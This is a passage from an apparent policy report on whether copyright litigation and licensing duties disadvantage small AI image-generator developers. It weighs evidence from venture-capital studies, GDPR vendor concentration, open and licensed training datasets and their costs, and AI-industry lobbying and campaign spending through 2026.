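Steven Marks, in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, argues that the years after Napster brought vigorous licensing and large investments in music services. Marks worked for the record companies' trade association, so he had an interest in this view. The law professor Randal Picker, in *Copyright and Innovation*, accepts that copyright shapes innovation but thinks Carrier says little about which rules would do better. He points out that Congress has sometimes changed copyright to let new firms in, creating statutory licences partly to prevent a possible monopoly in piano rolls, and later to make cable television possible.

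### Investors after the Cablevision ruling

Lerner and Rafert had a better way to measure a ruling's effect, because the ruling they studied helped technology companies in one place but not in another. Cablevision, a US cable television company, planned a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued in 2006 and won at first, but an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008. Investors saw this as good news for any "cloud" company that stored customers' files online. Over two days, shares in 25 such companies rose by more than 1 per cent beyond what market movements would predict.

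The two economists then compared venture capital in the ten quarters before the ruling with the ten that began with it. They calculated the share of information technology investment that went to cloud companies in the United States and in the EU, where the ruling had no force. The American share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more than the European one. They estimate that the ruling brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million over two and a half years, or up to $1.3 billion when they compare dollar amounts instead of shares.

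Several details support this conclusion. The effect was clear for companies that host customers' files but not for those that sell ready-made software, which had little to fear from copyright owners. It was also clear in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding. Investment in internet companies generally did not rise in the same way.

The size of the effect is much less certain, because the main comparison rests on only 40 data points. American cloud investment rose from an average of $131.0 million a quarter to $184.7 million, or 41 per cent, while European cloud investment rose from $7.0 million to $8.9 million, or 27 per cent. If American investment had grown at the European rate, it would have been about $180 million lower over the whole period, which is a quarter of the study's lowest estimate. That estimate is higher because it implies that American cloud investment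 would have fallen without the ruling. Such a fall is possible, since the financial crisis came in the same months, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Lerner and Rafert's evidence from France and Germany is weaker still. They found that cloud investment fell relative to the rest of the EU after courts in both countries ruled against online television recorders. But French cloud companies had received no venture capital in the three years before the ruling there, and German ones had received none in the two and a half years before theirs. After the French ruling, investment in France rose to an average of $0.45 million a quarter, so it fell relative to the rest of the EU only because it grew less.

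The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies that benefit from narrow copyright, commissioned the original version of the study. It also helped to fund the 2015 version, along with Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse.

Even if the effect was smaller than estimated, the results suggest that investors respond when a court settles a legal doubt. A clear US ruling that training image generators is fair use might bring money to small developers, and a ruling against it might drive money away. But the Cablevision case concerned customers recording programmes they had lawful access to, a much narrower question than copying billions of pictures from the web. Legal doubt may also matter less to investors during a boom, as the fundraising of Suno and MiniMax suggests.

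Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they could not observe investment by large companies. A ruling that lets start-ups train on copyrighted images also lets Google do it, so more venture capital would not necessarily make the market less concentrated.

### Patent lawsuits and venture capital

Lawsuits might also discourage investment when no single ruling stands out. Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2015) tested this in *The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity* by comparing patent suits in US federal courts from 1995 to 2012 with venture capital in the same district, industry and year. Investment rose with litigation up to a point, then fell where litigation was very heavy. The rise is probably because thriving industries attract both investors and lawsuits.

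The study estimates that investment started to fall at roughly 280 litigated patents in one industry, district and year. Few places reached that level, and the average was 2.4. It estimates the loss from excessive suits by ordinary patent owners at only $109 million over five years.

The result was very different for plaintiffs that had filed at least 20 suits, which they used as a stand-in for companies that own patents only to enforce them. Investment fell from the start as these suits increased. They estimate that without the suits, venture capital would have been $21.8 billion higher over five years, compared with the $131 billion actually invested. The uncertainty is large, with a range of $8.1 billion to $41.8 billion, and the effect is no longer statistically significant if the threshold is 25 suits. CCIA paid for this study too, and Rafert worked on both.

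Later research supports this. Economic Innovation Group's *The Role of Patent Litigation in Declining Economic Dynamism* cites a finding that firms cut their yearly research spending by 25 per cent after losing to such plaintiffs.

Most copyright owners who sue image developers differ from the companies that buy patents in order to sue over them. Disney, Getty and Evox sell pictures or films, and each has sued only a few AI companies. Copyright suits over AI are also far rarer than patent suits, which numbered more than 5,000 in 2012. The patent record would be more comparable to copyright disputes if companies began buying copyrights in order to sue over them.

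However, the study shows that unclear rights make the effects of litigation worse. The link between litigation and investment was strongest in software, where it is often hard to tell what a patent covers, and almost absent in medicines and chemicals. Fair use leaves developers of image generators with similar uncertainty.

The patent record also complicates Jing's argument that small firms are rarely worth suing. Kiebzak and colleagues cite research showing that at least 55 per cent of the companies sued by patent-enforcement firms had revenue of $10 million a year or less. Small companies far outnumber large ones, so these plaintiffs may still prefer rich targets, but that preference did not stop them from suing small companies.

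### When customers prefer the safer supplier

A legal change can also hurt small firms through their customers. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It made websites more careful about the outside vendors that supply their advertising, visitor statistics and other services, because these vendors often handle personal data.

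Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors used by 27,303 websites through 2018. Their software visited each site as if from France, first just before the GDPR's enforcement deadline in May and then 13 more times by early December. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4.

The sites mostly dropped smaller vendors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for all vendors rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase, since the index for the other vendors fell by 6 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

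By the end of the year, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their starting levels, but the concentration index for advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6 per cent higher than before.

The recovery is hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, because the law also influenced websites outside Europe. Vendor use had grown by 6 per cent in the year before the deadline, so a return to the old level may still have been a loss. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less careful when they saw little enforcement. Peukert, who proposed the statutory licence for AI training, and other colleagues studied the same change separately, using data collected from the United States. They also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant role.

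Something similar could happen with image generators if business customers choose large developers for the indemnities they offer. The websites made their choice before any regulator had acted, so small developers could lose business customers before a court rules against them.

A website that used 14 vendors could drop two without much trouble when the GDPR took effect, whereas a designer who likes Midjourney's pictures would have to give up the product. The GDPR also applied to every vendor at once, but a copyright suit may drive customers away from one developer without affecting its small rivals.

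### Exempting small firms

Legislators can try to prevent these effects by treating small firms differently. The EU did so in Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, the same law that contains the text and data mining exceptions. Article 17 makes platforms such as YouTube responsible for copyrighted works that users post without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must make its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. In practice, platforms often do the latter by filtering uploads with software.

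A platform has lighter duties if it has been available in the EU for less than three years and has yearly turnover below €10 million. It still has to seek licences and remove works when owners complain, but it doesn't have to filter new uploads. If it averages more than 5 million visitors a month, it must also try to stop removed works from reappearing.

A similar exemption for image generators would help only very new developers. Midjourney and Stability AI both released their generators in 2022, so they would fail the age test, and Midjourney's revenue is at least 15 times the limit. A start-up would lose the exemption after three years even if it had hardly any sales.

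A fixed limit also creates a sudden cost for a firm that grows past it. Suppose the full duties cost €2 million a year (an invented figure). A two-year-old platform whose turnover rose from €9.9 million to €10.1 million would gain €200,000 in sales but take on €2 million in new costs. Its owners might decide to stay small, or sell to a larger company that already had the software. A royalty set as a share of revenue would avoid this jump.

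There is little evidence on whether Article 17's exemption has kept small platforms in business. EU countries had until June 2021 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. The data mining exception for companies, which matters much more to image developers, has no lighter terms for small ones, so a start-up has to respect the same opt-outs as Google.

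## Can small developers get lawful training images?

A small developer could avoid opt-outs and training claims by using only pictures it clearly has permission to copy. It could collect pictures that anyone may use, pay for access to a commercial archive, or negotiate with individual owners. It could also adapt somebody else's model and skip most of the collecting. The quality and cost of these options largely determine how far lawsuits and licensing rules shut small firms out.

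### Pictures that are free to use

Some pictures are free to use because their copyright has expired or the owner has given it up. Others carry a Creative Commons licence, a standard form that lets anyone reuse a work on conditions such as crediting the photographer or not making money from it.

In *CommonCanvas* (2024), Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues tested whether Creative Commons pictures were enough to train an image generator. They found about 70 million suitable ones on Flickr, of which about 26 million allowed commercial use. Few had usable captions, so the team used an AI model, BLIP-2, to describe each picture. They then trained their own image generators and asked people to choose between the results and images from Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI had trained on scraped pictures.

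People preferred the model trained on the commercial pictures to Stable Diffusion 2 only 37 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have been a tie. Adding the non-commercial pictures raised this to 38 per cent. A larger model, with about three times as many parameters, did roughly as well as Stable Diffusion 2, but it had also trained on the non-commercial pictures, which a business could not use. Since those pictures made so little difference to the small model, a larger one trained only on the commercial set might have come close too.

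The captions also gave the model less chance to connect characters' names with their appearance. BLIP-2, for example, described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears and left out the name. CommonCanvas drew famous characters less faithfully than Stable Diffusion 2, although prompts that hinted at Elsa or Harry Potter could still produce a resemblance. Openly licensed pictures therefore don't rule out copyright claims over a model's output, since someone who photographs a Snoopy toy can license the photograph but not the character.

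Creative Commons conditions also leave some legal doubt, because it is unclear how a model could credit every photographer it learned from. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by including only works that are in the public domain or whose owners have waived their rights. The team gathered 38 million pictures from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and a wildlife site. They removed millions of scanned documents, then the half of the remaining images with the lowest aesthetic scores, which left 12.4 million. None of the web addresses appeared in a large opt-out registry run by the team's own company, Spawning, whereas a quarter of those in one older web dataset did. However, the pictures are disproportionately old and Western, so a model that used them would probably be trained on many botanical prints and few images of modern phones.

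With government funding, the Japanese company AiHUB trained a model from scratch on about 10 million Flickr photographs with no known copyright restrictions (Mizutani, Matano and colleagues, *oboro*, 2025). The model scored 30 per cent on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects the prompt asked for, in the right number, colours and positions. Two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, scored 42 and 54 per cent. AiHUB's model also drew people badly and failed at fantasy scenes and some styles of illustration.

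On another test of how well pictures match their prompts, oboro beat both older models, so the ranking depends on the measure. A version trained further on licensed illustrations did much better, and human raters preferred it to Stable Diffusion XL 88 per cent of the time. AiHUB has not released that version, so outsiders can't repeat the test. But the result suggests that a small developer with lawful pictures has a better chance in a narrow market, such as anime, than against a general-purpose generator.

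### The newest open collection

The supply of free pictures has grown a lot since CommonCanvas. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) provides 100 million captioned training pictures from Flickr and Wikimedia, all under terms that allow commercial use. That is nearly four times as many as CommonCanvas had for commercial use. The team hosts the pictures instead of just linking to them, so a start-up can download the whole collection without crawling the web.

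The pictures are small, averaging 479 by 587 pixels, about a quarter of the area of a 1,024-pixel square. A developer that wanted sharper output would need the originals, and Meyer and colleagues note that Flickr has restricted access to its Creative Commons pictures.

*GEAR* (2026) gives an early idea of the quality of models trained on GPIC. The best of its models, which have about a billion parameters, scored 0.33 on GenEval, or 0.48 when a language model first expanded the prompts. The table compares these results with other models' scores. The scores for Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev, a model from the small German developer Black Forest Labs, come from a comparison in *Know, then Draw* (2026).

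| Model | Training pictures | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| oboro | About 10 million, no known copyright restrictions | 0.30 |
| GEAR | 100 million, openly licensed | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Web scrape | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Undisclosed | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Undisclosed | 0.82 |

The gap between FLUX.1-dev and the models trained on open pictures is wide, but the pictures are only one possible reason. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as GEAR. GEAR was also trained on each picture only once, at low resolution, and its training stopped before it had finished improving. The aim was to compare training methods, not to build a product. A fairer test would train a competitive design on GPIC with a normal amount of computing. Until someone publishes such a test, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the data.

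### How many pictures a small firm needs

Gokaslan and colleagues also trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of 1.1 billion, 90 million, 10 million and 1 million pictures from a web scrape. Automated quality scores fell only for the version trained on 1 million. They warn that such scores often miss what people notice. Stable Diffusion 2 is also a small model by today's standards, and larger models can make use of more data.

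*Know, then Draw* puts numbers on this. Its researchers trained 18 models of different sizes to predict pictures piece by piece and fitted a formula to their errors:

error = 5.72 + 0.32 × (N ÷ 10⁸)^−0.47 + 1.73 × (D ÷ 10⁹)^−0.44

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of pieces of data the model has processed, counting repeats. If D rises from 1 billion to 10 billion, the last term falls from 1.73 to 0.63. Another tenfold increase takes it only to 0.23. The first increase therefore lowers the term nearly three times as much as the second.

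The formula also implies that model size and data should each grow roughly with the square root of computing power, so a developer with 100 times as much computing power would want a model about 10 times as large and about 10 times as much data. Reusing the same pictures in training could meet some of that need, but new pictures are usually more useful. A limited supply of lawful pictures may therefore matter little to a ten-person start-up, which can't afford the computing power to use billions of them, but it matters more to a firm such as Midjourney, which has the revenue to train larger models and competes with Google.

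### Open datasets that include scraped pictures

A start-up also has to check what an "open" licence covers. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 103.8 million captioned pictures released under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. But about 65 million of them, or 62 per cent, came from two large web scrapes, LAION and COYO. The team can license only the rights it holds, not the copyright of millions of photographers. It removed watermarked pictures and those from known stock agencies, but states that these filters do not amount to legal clearance.

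MONET also contains nearly 14 million pictures made by image generators, about 13 per cent of the total. Two of those generators are versions of FLUX, and Black Forest Labs has not disclosed what it trained FLUX.1 on. A developer that trains on their output therefore does not know whose pictures it is indirectly learning from.

Even the more careful projects depend on scraped data at some stage. The captions for CommonCanvas came from BLIP-2, a model trained on 400 million scraped pictures. The oboro team used a component from FLUX.1 to compress its pictures. Gokaslan and colleagues think short captions carry little copyright risk, and they are probably right, but these projects do not show that a developer can do entirely without scraped pictures.

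### Licensed archives

Adobe and Getty Images can get lawful training images more easily than small developers because they already run picture agencies. Adobe says it trained its first Firefly models on Adobe Stock, openly licensed work and public domain images. Getty built its generator with the chip company Nvidia and trained it on its own library of creative pictures. Both pay contributors, Adobe through a bonus and Getty through a share of the generator's revenue.

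Bria, a small Israeli developer with no archive of its own, licenses pictures from several agencies, including Getty, and pays owners based on its estimate of how much their work influenced each generated picture. It was one of the first firms that Fairly Trained certified. Its deals show that a start-up can get licences without paying tens of millions of dollars up front, if owners will accept payment from later sales. But Getty also invests in Bria and competes with it, so other start-ups may not get the same terms.

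Research papers give little idea of how good these products are. *Know, then Draw* compares 15 models, none from Adobe, Getty or Bria. These companies' customers are mostly businesses that want to avoid legal trouble, and some will accept slightly worse pictures in return.

Buyers of licensed data also have to trust the seller. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) point out that a buyer can't judge data without seeing it, but anyone who has seen it can copy it. They add that even close inspection doesn't reveal whether the seller had the rights to every item.

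Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5 per cent of the pictures used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-made, including some from Midjourney. Adobe Stock accepts AI-made pictures from contributors, so Adobe had permission from the people who uploaded them but not from the artists whose work had trained Midjourney. Few courts are likely to treat training on such a picture as copying those artists' work, unless the picture closely resembles it. The report is more damaging to Adobe's marketing, which presented Firefly as an alternative to models like Midjourney's. It also weakens Firefly as evidence that licensed pictures are enough to train an image generator, since part of Firefly's training came indirectly from scraped ones.

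### What pictures cost

Pictures cost less to license than books or news. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, the stock site Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures to AI firms for roughly $6 million, or 2 to 4 cents each. Shutterstock signed deals of $25 million to $30 million each with Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple. By comparison, Microsoft paid $5,000 for each book it licensed from HarperCollins.

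At Freepik's prices, 100 million pictures would cost $2 million to $4 million. That is at most 2 per cent of Midjourney's annual revenue, even on the lowest estimate. A start-up with $2 million could not afford it, and one that had raised $13 million, as Ross Intelligence did, could but would have much less left for other expenses. Two billion pictures, the number Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion, would cost $40 million to $80 million, which only a few small developers could afford.

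Whether a small developer can buy images also depends on how the seller charges. If the price is per picture, a start-up can buy 20 million pictures for less than $1 million and add them to a free collection such as GPIC. It could choose subjects the free collection lacks, such as recent products or studio portraits. It could not afford a flat fee of $25 million for a whole archive.

These licences are also mostly non-exclusive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major deals, including two for stock pictures, and both of those let the seller license the same work to others. This weakens the fear that large developers will tie up the supply of images through exclusive deals, at least for ordinary photographs. However, the list draws on announcements, company filings and press reports, and most data deals stay private.

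Only 7 of the 24 licensing deals pay the original creators. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count Shutterstock's fund for its contributors as partial payment. If the purpose of requiring small developers to buy licences is to treat artists fairly, the present market is an inefficient way to do it.

### Famous characters

Owners of famous characters have far more power over price than stock agencies do, because a free photograph can't replace a character like Darth Vader. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years, mainly for use in its video generator, Sora. The licence was to be exclusive for the first year, and Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the deal fell through.

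While it lasted, the agreement was the clearest example in this field of what large developers can get and small ones can't. Disney was suing Midjourney over the same kind of pictures at the time. But the deal was about what users could generate, so it was closer to a settlement of possible claims over outputs than to a purchase of training data. Its collapse also shows that an expensive licence doesn't guarantee a successful product. A small developer can offer a useful image generator without Disney's characters, provided its filters keep them out.

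### Training costs compared with picture costs

The AI industry as a whole spends far more on computing power than on data, which some people cite as a reason to doubt that copyright matters much. But a small developer training one model may not spend far more on computing power than on data.

*Know, then Draw* documents such a model. It has about 3 billion parameters and, using rewritten prompts, scored 0.86 on GenEval, slightly above FLUX.1-dev. Training it took about 6,600 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia H100s. The table converts this and some related figures to dollars at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The amounts are rough because some of the work ran on other chips.

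| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning GPIC | 1,500 | $4,500 |
| Training the *Know, then Draw* model | 6,600 | $19,800 |
| Building MONET | 175,000 | $525,000 |
| Training Stable Diffusion 2 (Stability AI's estimate) | 200,000 | $600,000 |
| Licensing 100 million pictures at 2 to 4 cents | None | $2 million to $4 million |

Licensing 100 million pictures for the *Know, then Draw* model would have cost 100 to 200 times as much as its final training run. Even for Stable Diffusion 2, licensing the same number would have cost more than three times as much as the computing. A duty to license could therefore make pictures the largest single cost of training a small model.

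The comparison leaves out the computing a developer pays for beyond the final training run, both for experiments and, once it has customers, for generating their pictures. It also leaves out researchers' pay and the possibility that one licence covers several models, which would spread its cost.

Free images still take computing power to prepare for training. Aubin and colleagues used about 27 times as many GPU-hours to prepare MONET as the *Know, then Draw* researchers used to train their model. Nearly four-fifths of the preparation hours went on writing new captions. Aubin's and Chandrasegaran's teams have published their results, so a start-up doesn't have to repeat the work. Public collections of this kind probably help small developers more than large ones, which could afford to build their own.

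### Few buyers and fewer sellers

The firms that buy training data are mostly large. The UK government found that four AI companies, all American, made the roughly 14 major deals in 2024 that involved content owned in the UK. The count isn't limited to pictures and leaves out small deals, but it still suggests that British owners have been selling mainly to large foreign companies and not to the start-ups the government hopes to encourage.

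There are also fewer sellers of stock pictures. Getty and Shutterstock announced a merger in January 2025 that valued the combined company at about $3.7 billion. US antitrust officials cleared it without conditions in August 2025. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an in-depth investigation later that year, after finding that the merger might leave British customers with higher prices and worse terms.

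Shutterstock earned $104 million from licensing to AI developers in 2023, about 12 per cent of its revenue. If it merged with Getty, the combined company would have less reason to cut its prices for a start-up, because a developer that disliked Getty's terms could no longer turn to Shutterstock. The company would also own a generator that competes with its customers. Large developers would be in a stronger position, since a buyer spending $25 million can bargain, and Google and Meta have their own users' pictures as an alternative.

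Adobe Stock and Freepik remain separate sellers, which limits this power. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also argue that free public collections hold down the prices private sellers can charge. GPIC strengthens that argument for everyday scenes, such as houses, birds and mountains, but does little to support it for news photographs or pictures of celebrities, where Getty has fewer rivals.

### Building on another developer's model

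Small firms that fine-tune an open-weight model avoid most of these costs. They need only a few thousand pictures of their own, and the original developer has already paid for the computing.

However, fine-tuning on lawful images doesn't reliably remove works that the base model has memorised, so the firm selling the fine-tuned version could face a claim if courts treat those memorised works as copies. The firm probably couldn't recover its losses from the base model's maker, because many open models, including one version of FLUX.1, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides no warranty.

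Mizutani and colleagues say that most competing models have undisclosed training data and that this keeps anime studios from using them commercially. Japanese law allows much training without permission, but AiHUB expected audiences to object to anime made with unlicensed work. It therefore planned to train one base model on cleared pictures and then adapt it for each studio with the studio's own drawings.

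A high-quality base model trained on images cleared for that use would help many small firms, because each could fine-tune it without taking on legal risk from its maker's training data. None of the openly licensed models described here is good enough yet for general use. A start-up that builds on FLUX or a similar model instead avoids paying for training images, but if that model's maker lost in court, the start-up might have to start again with a different model.

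## Who shapes copyright rules for AI, and with what money

Whether a small developer has to pay for training pictures depends partly on rules that courts and governments have not settled, and the companies affected spend money to influence those rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when a government writes rules that suit the firms it regulates. George Stigler, who did much to develop the idea, argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps newcomers out. If this holds for image generators, large developers would press for licensing requirements that only they could afford.

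### How companies press their case

Registered lobbying is the most visible way companies try to shape copyright rules for AI. A company that lobbies Congress or US federal agencies generally has to report each quarter how much it spent and which subjects it raised. But a company that uses its own staff doesn't have to register unless it spends more than $16,000 in a quarter, so a start-up can lobby a senator's office without reporting it. The reports also leave out responses to public consultations and arguments in court, where companies usually explain their views on copyright in the most detail.

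Companies also work through trade associations, and both pay for research. The CCIA paid for the studies of lawsuits and venture capital by Lerner, Rafert and their colleagues. On the copyright owners' side, CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, commissioned a 2024 study forecasting that AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The sponsors' interest in these results doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to check the methods.

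Outsiders to a case can also send written arguments to the court. In US elections, wealthy donors can give to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

### What companies report spending

Spending on US federal lobbying came to $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work, which is about 2.4 per cent of LegiList's total. Copyright is only one part of that work.

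The large developers' own totals cover every subject they lobby on. For 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Google's parent company Alphabet and $9.36 million for Microsoft. The table's quarterly figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft come from Issue One, which campaigns on money in politics, by way of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology firms.

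| Organisation | Quarter | Spending | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January to March 2026 | $7.1 million | Many, including copyright |
| Alphabet | January to March 2026 | $4.1 million | Many, including copyright |
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | $2.6 million | Many |
| OpenAI | January to March 2026 | $1.02 million | AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy |
| Axel Springer | April to June 2026 | $110,000 | Copyright and AI |

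The figure for OpenAI is from the Revolving Door Project, which adds that the company also hired an outside lobbying firm.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives a single sum of $890,000, which makes spending on copyright hard to separate out. The report has three subject pages, one of them for copyright, patents and trademarks, and it also mentions copyright on its computer industry page. The amount spent on copyright could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the $890,000. The site congress.wiki, which ranks lobbying subjects, splits totals evenly between them. That method would put about $297,000 on the copyright page, but lobbyists don't divide their time evenly.

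Copyright owners' lobbying reports are just as hard to break down by issue. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, lobbies on copyright along with tax, trade and children's safety online. Sony Music's report for the second quarter of 2026 listed several AI bills and one on music royalties, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying reports.

Axel Springer, the German publisher that owns Politico, is unusual in that its in-house lobbying reports concentrate on copyright and AI. It spent about $1.01 million on US lobbying from July 2024 to early 2026, including outside firms, by Legis1's count. Despite its modest budget, it may spend a third as much on this subject as OpenAI if the even split is right, or far more than OpenAI if it isn't. It also has a deal worth tens of millions of euros to license its journalism to OpenAI.

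*Generative Influence*, by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) of the campaign group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Adobe had 48, as many as Amazon, a much bigger company. Most of these people also lobbied on other issues, and the report's search for terms like "artificial intelligence" misses anyone who described the work differently.

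Midjourney, Stability AI, Black Forest Labs and Bria are not among the leading spenders in any of these counts. Lawmakers do sometimes hear from small developers, though. Stability AI's head of public policy testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and copyright in July 2023, alongside representatives of Adobe and Universal Music and Karla Ortiz, one of the illustrators suing Stability AI.

Lobbying is also a fixed cost. If Midjourney lobbied all year at the rate Meta did in the first quarter of 2026, it would spend $28.4 million, or 14 per cent of the lowest estimate of its revenue. The same sum is about 0.01 per cent of Meta's revenue of around $200 billion. A small developer that wants the same rule as Meta can leave the lobbying to Meta, so the gap in spending matters most where their interests differ.

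Anthropic and OpenAI are quickly increasing their lobbying budgets. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported record spending by both companies in the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reported new records in the second quarter, when Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta's spending hardly changed, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

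These totals vary by source. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million together for the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas The Next Web's figures add up to $4.4 million. POGO's total may be higher because it adds the fees that outside lobbying firms report. LegiList warns against doing so, because a company's own figure is meant to include them already.

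### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Technology donors spent far more on the November 2026 congressional elections than the AI companies spent on lobbying. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. About $170 million of this was crypto money, leaving roughly $80 million for AI.

Two networks of committees did much of the AI spending. One, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed, which also tracks campaign money. The network's main backers are OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, along with the venture capital firm a16z. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a16z, together gave $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*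 (2026). By autumn the network had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million, by Citation Needed's count.

The rival network, Public First, says it wants stronger safeguards, and most of its money comes from Anthropic. Public First Action, the non-profit behind it, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Only part of that can have gone into elections, because Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's donations on them.

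The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one New York candidate, Alex Bores (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their most expensive effort in the general election failed, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

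Neither network's stated aims include copyright, and their main backers agree that training is fair use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended that position in court, and a16z has argued for it since 2023. A candidate who took money from either side would therefore have no donor asking for a licensing duty. The campaign could still affect copyright indirectly, because a federal law that overrode state AI rules might also stop states from making developers disclose their training data. OpenAI opposed one such rule in December 2025, when its copyright counsel told California lawmakers that developers should not have to tell copyright owners whether their works are in a training set (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Tells Calif. to Nix Copyright Disclosure*, 2025).

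### What OpenAI and Google asked Washington for

In February 2025 the White House invited ideas for an AI Action Plan, and more than 10,000 people and organisations replied. OpenAI asked the government to protect American developers' ability to train on copyrighted material, and argued that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, according to TechSpot. Google asked for "balanced" copyright rules, such as fair use and text and data mining exceptions, which it said let developers avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Getty Images, which was suing Stability AI at the time, submitted its *Comments in Response to the Request for Information* (2025) two days after OpenAI's submission. More than 400 film and music figures signed an open letter urging the White House not to weaken copyright.

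The plan, published in July 2025, made no recommendation on copyright, so neither side got a rule. In a speech that day, however, President Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. In it, the administration said it believes that training does not infringe copyright, but acknowledged the opposing view and asked Congress not to interfere while the courts decide. Both sides could accept the framework because it postponed the main decision. The administration also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain with AI companies as a group "without incurring antitrust liability". In its *MPA Statement on White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Motion Picture Association welcomed the framework and praised the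 government for acknowledging that people disagree.

Congress has passed no law on AI training. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes several bills that would help copyright owners. The TRAIN Act would let owners see a developer's training records to find out whether the developer used their work. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it in 2025, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild support it. Other proposals would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material.

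The TRAIN Act would probably affect small image developers unevenly. Those that trained on a public list of links would have little left to disclose, but those that kept their sources secret might have to answer requests from many photographers, with a staff as small as the one that had to assemble Midjourney's training data for the studios.

The US government gave OpenAI its clearest support in September 2026, in the New York Times' lawsuit against the company. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) told the court that copying text to train a language model is a highly transformative use. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says this is apparently the federal government's first direct intervention in a copyright case about AI training. The judge doesn't have to follow the statement, which departs from the Copyright Office's more cautious report. A court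 order has kept the report's author, Shira Perlmutter, in her post while she contests her dismissal, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order.

The Justice Department used the argument about small developers to defend a very large one. It warned that if courts rejected fair use, "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary" for licence fees. It offered no figures or examples, and took no position on whether a licensing system would be workable. Its argument concerned training on text and did not extend to image generators. The department did mention pictures as a benefit of language models, noting that a writer with little money can use one to illustrate an article instead of hiring a photographer or buying a licence. Photographers complain about this same loss of business.

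### How Britain dropped the opt-out

In December 2024 the UK government proposed its initially preferred option, a broad exception for data mining from which copyright owners could opt out, together with rules on transparency. It also asked about the three other options that its impact assessment later compared.

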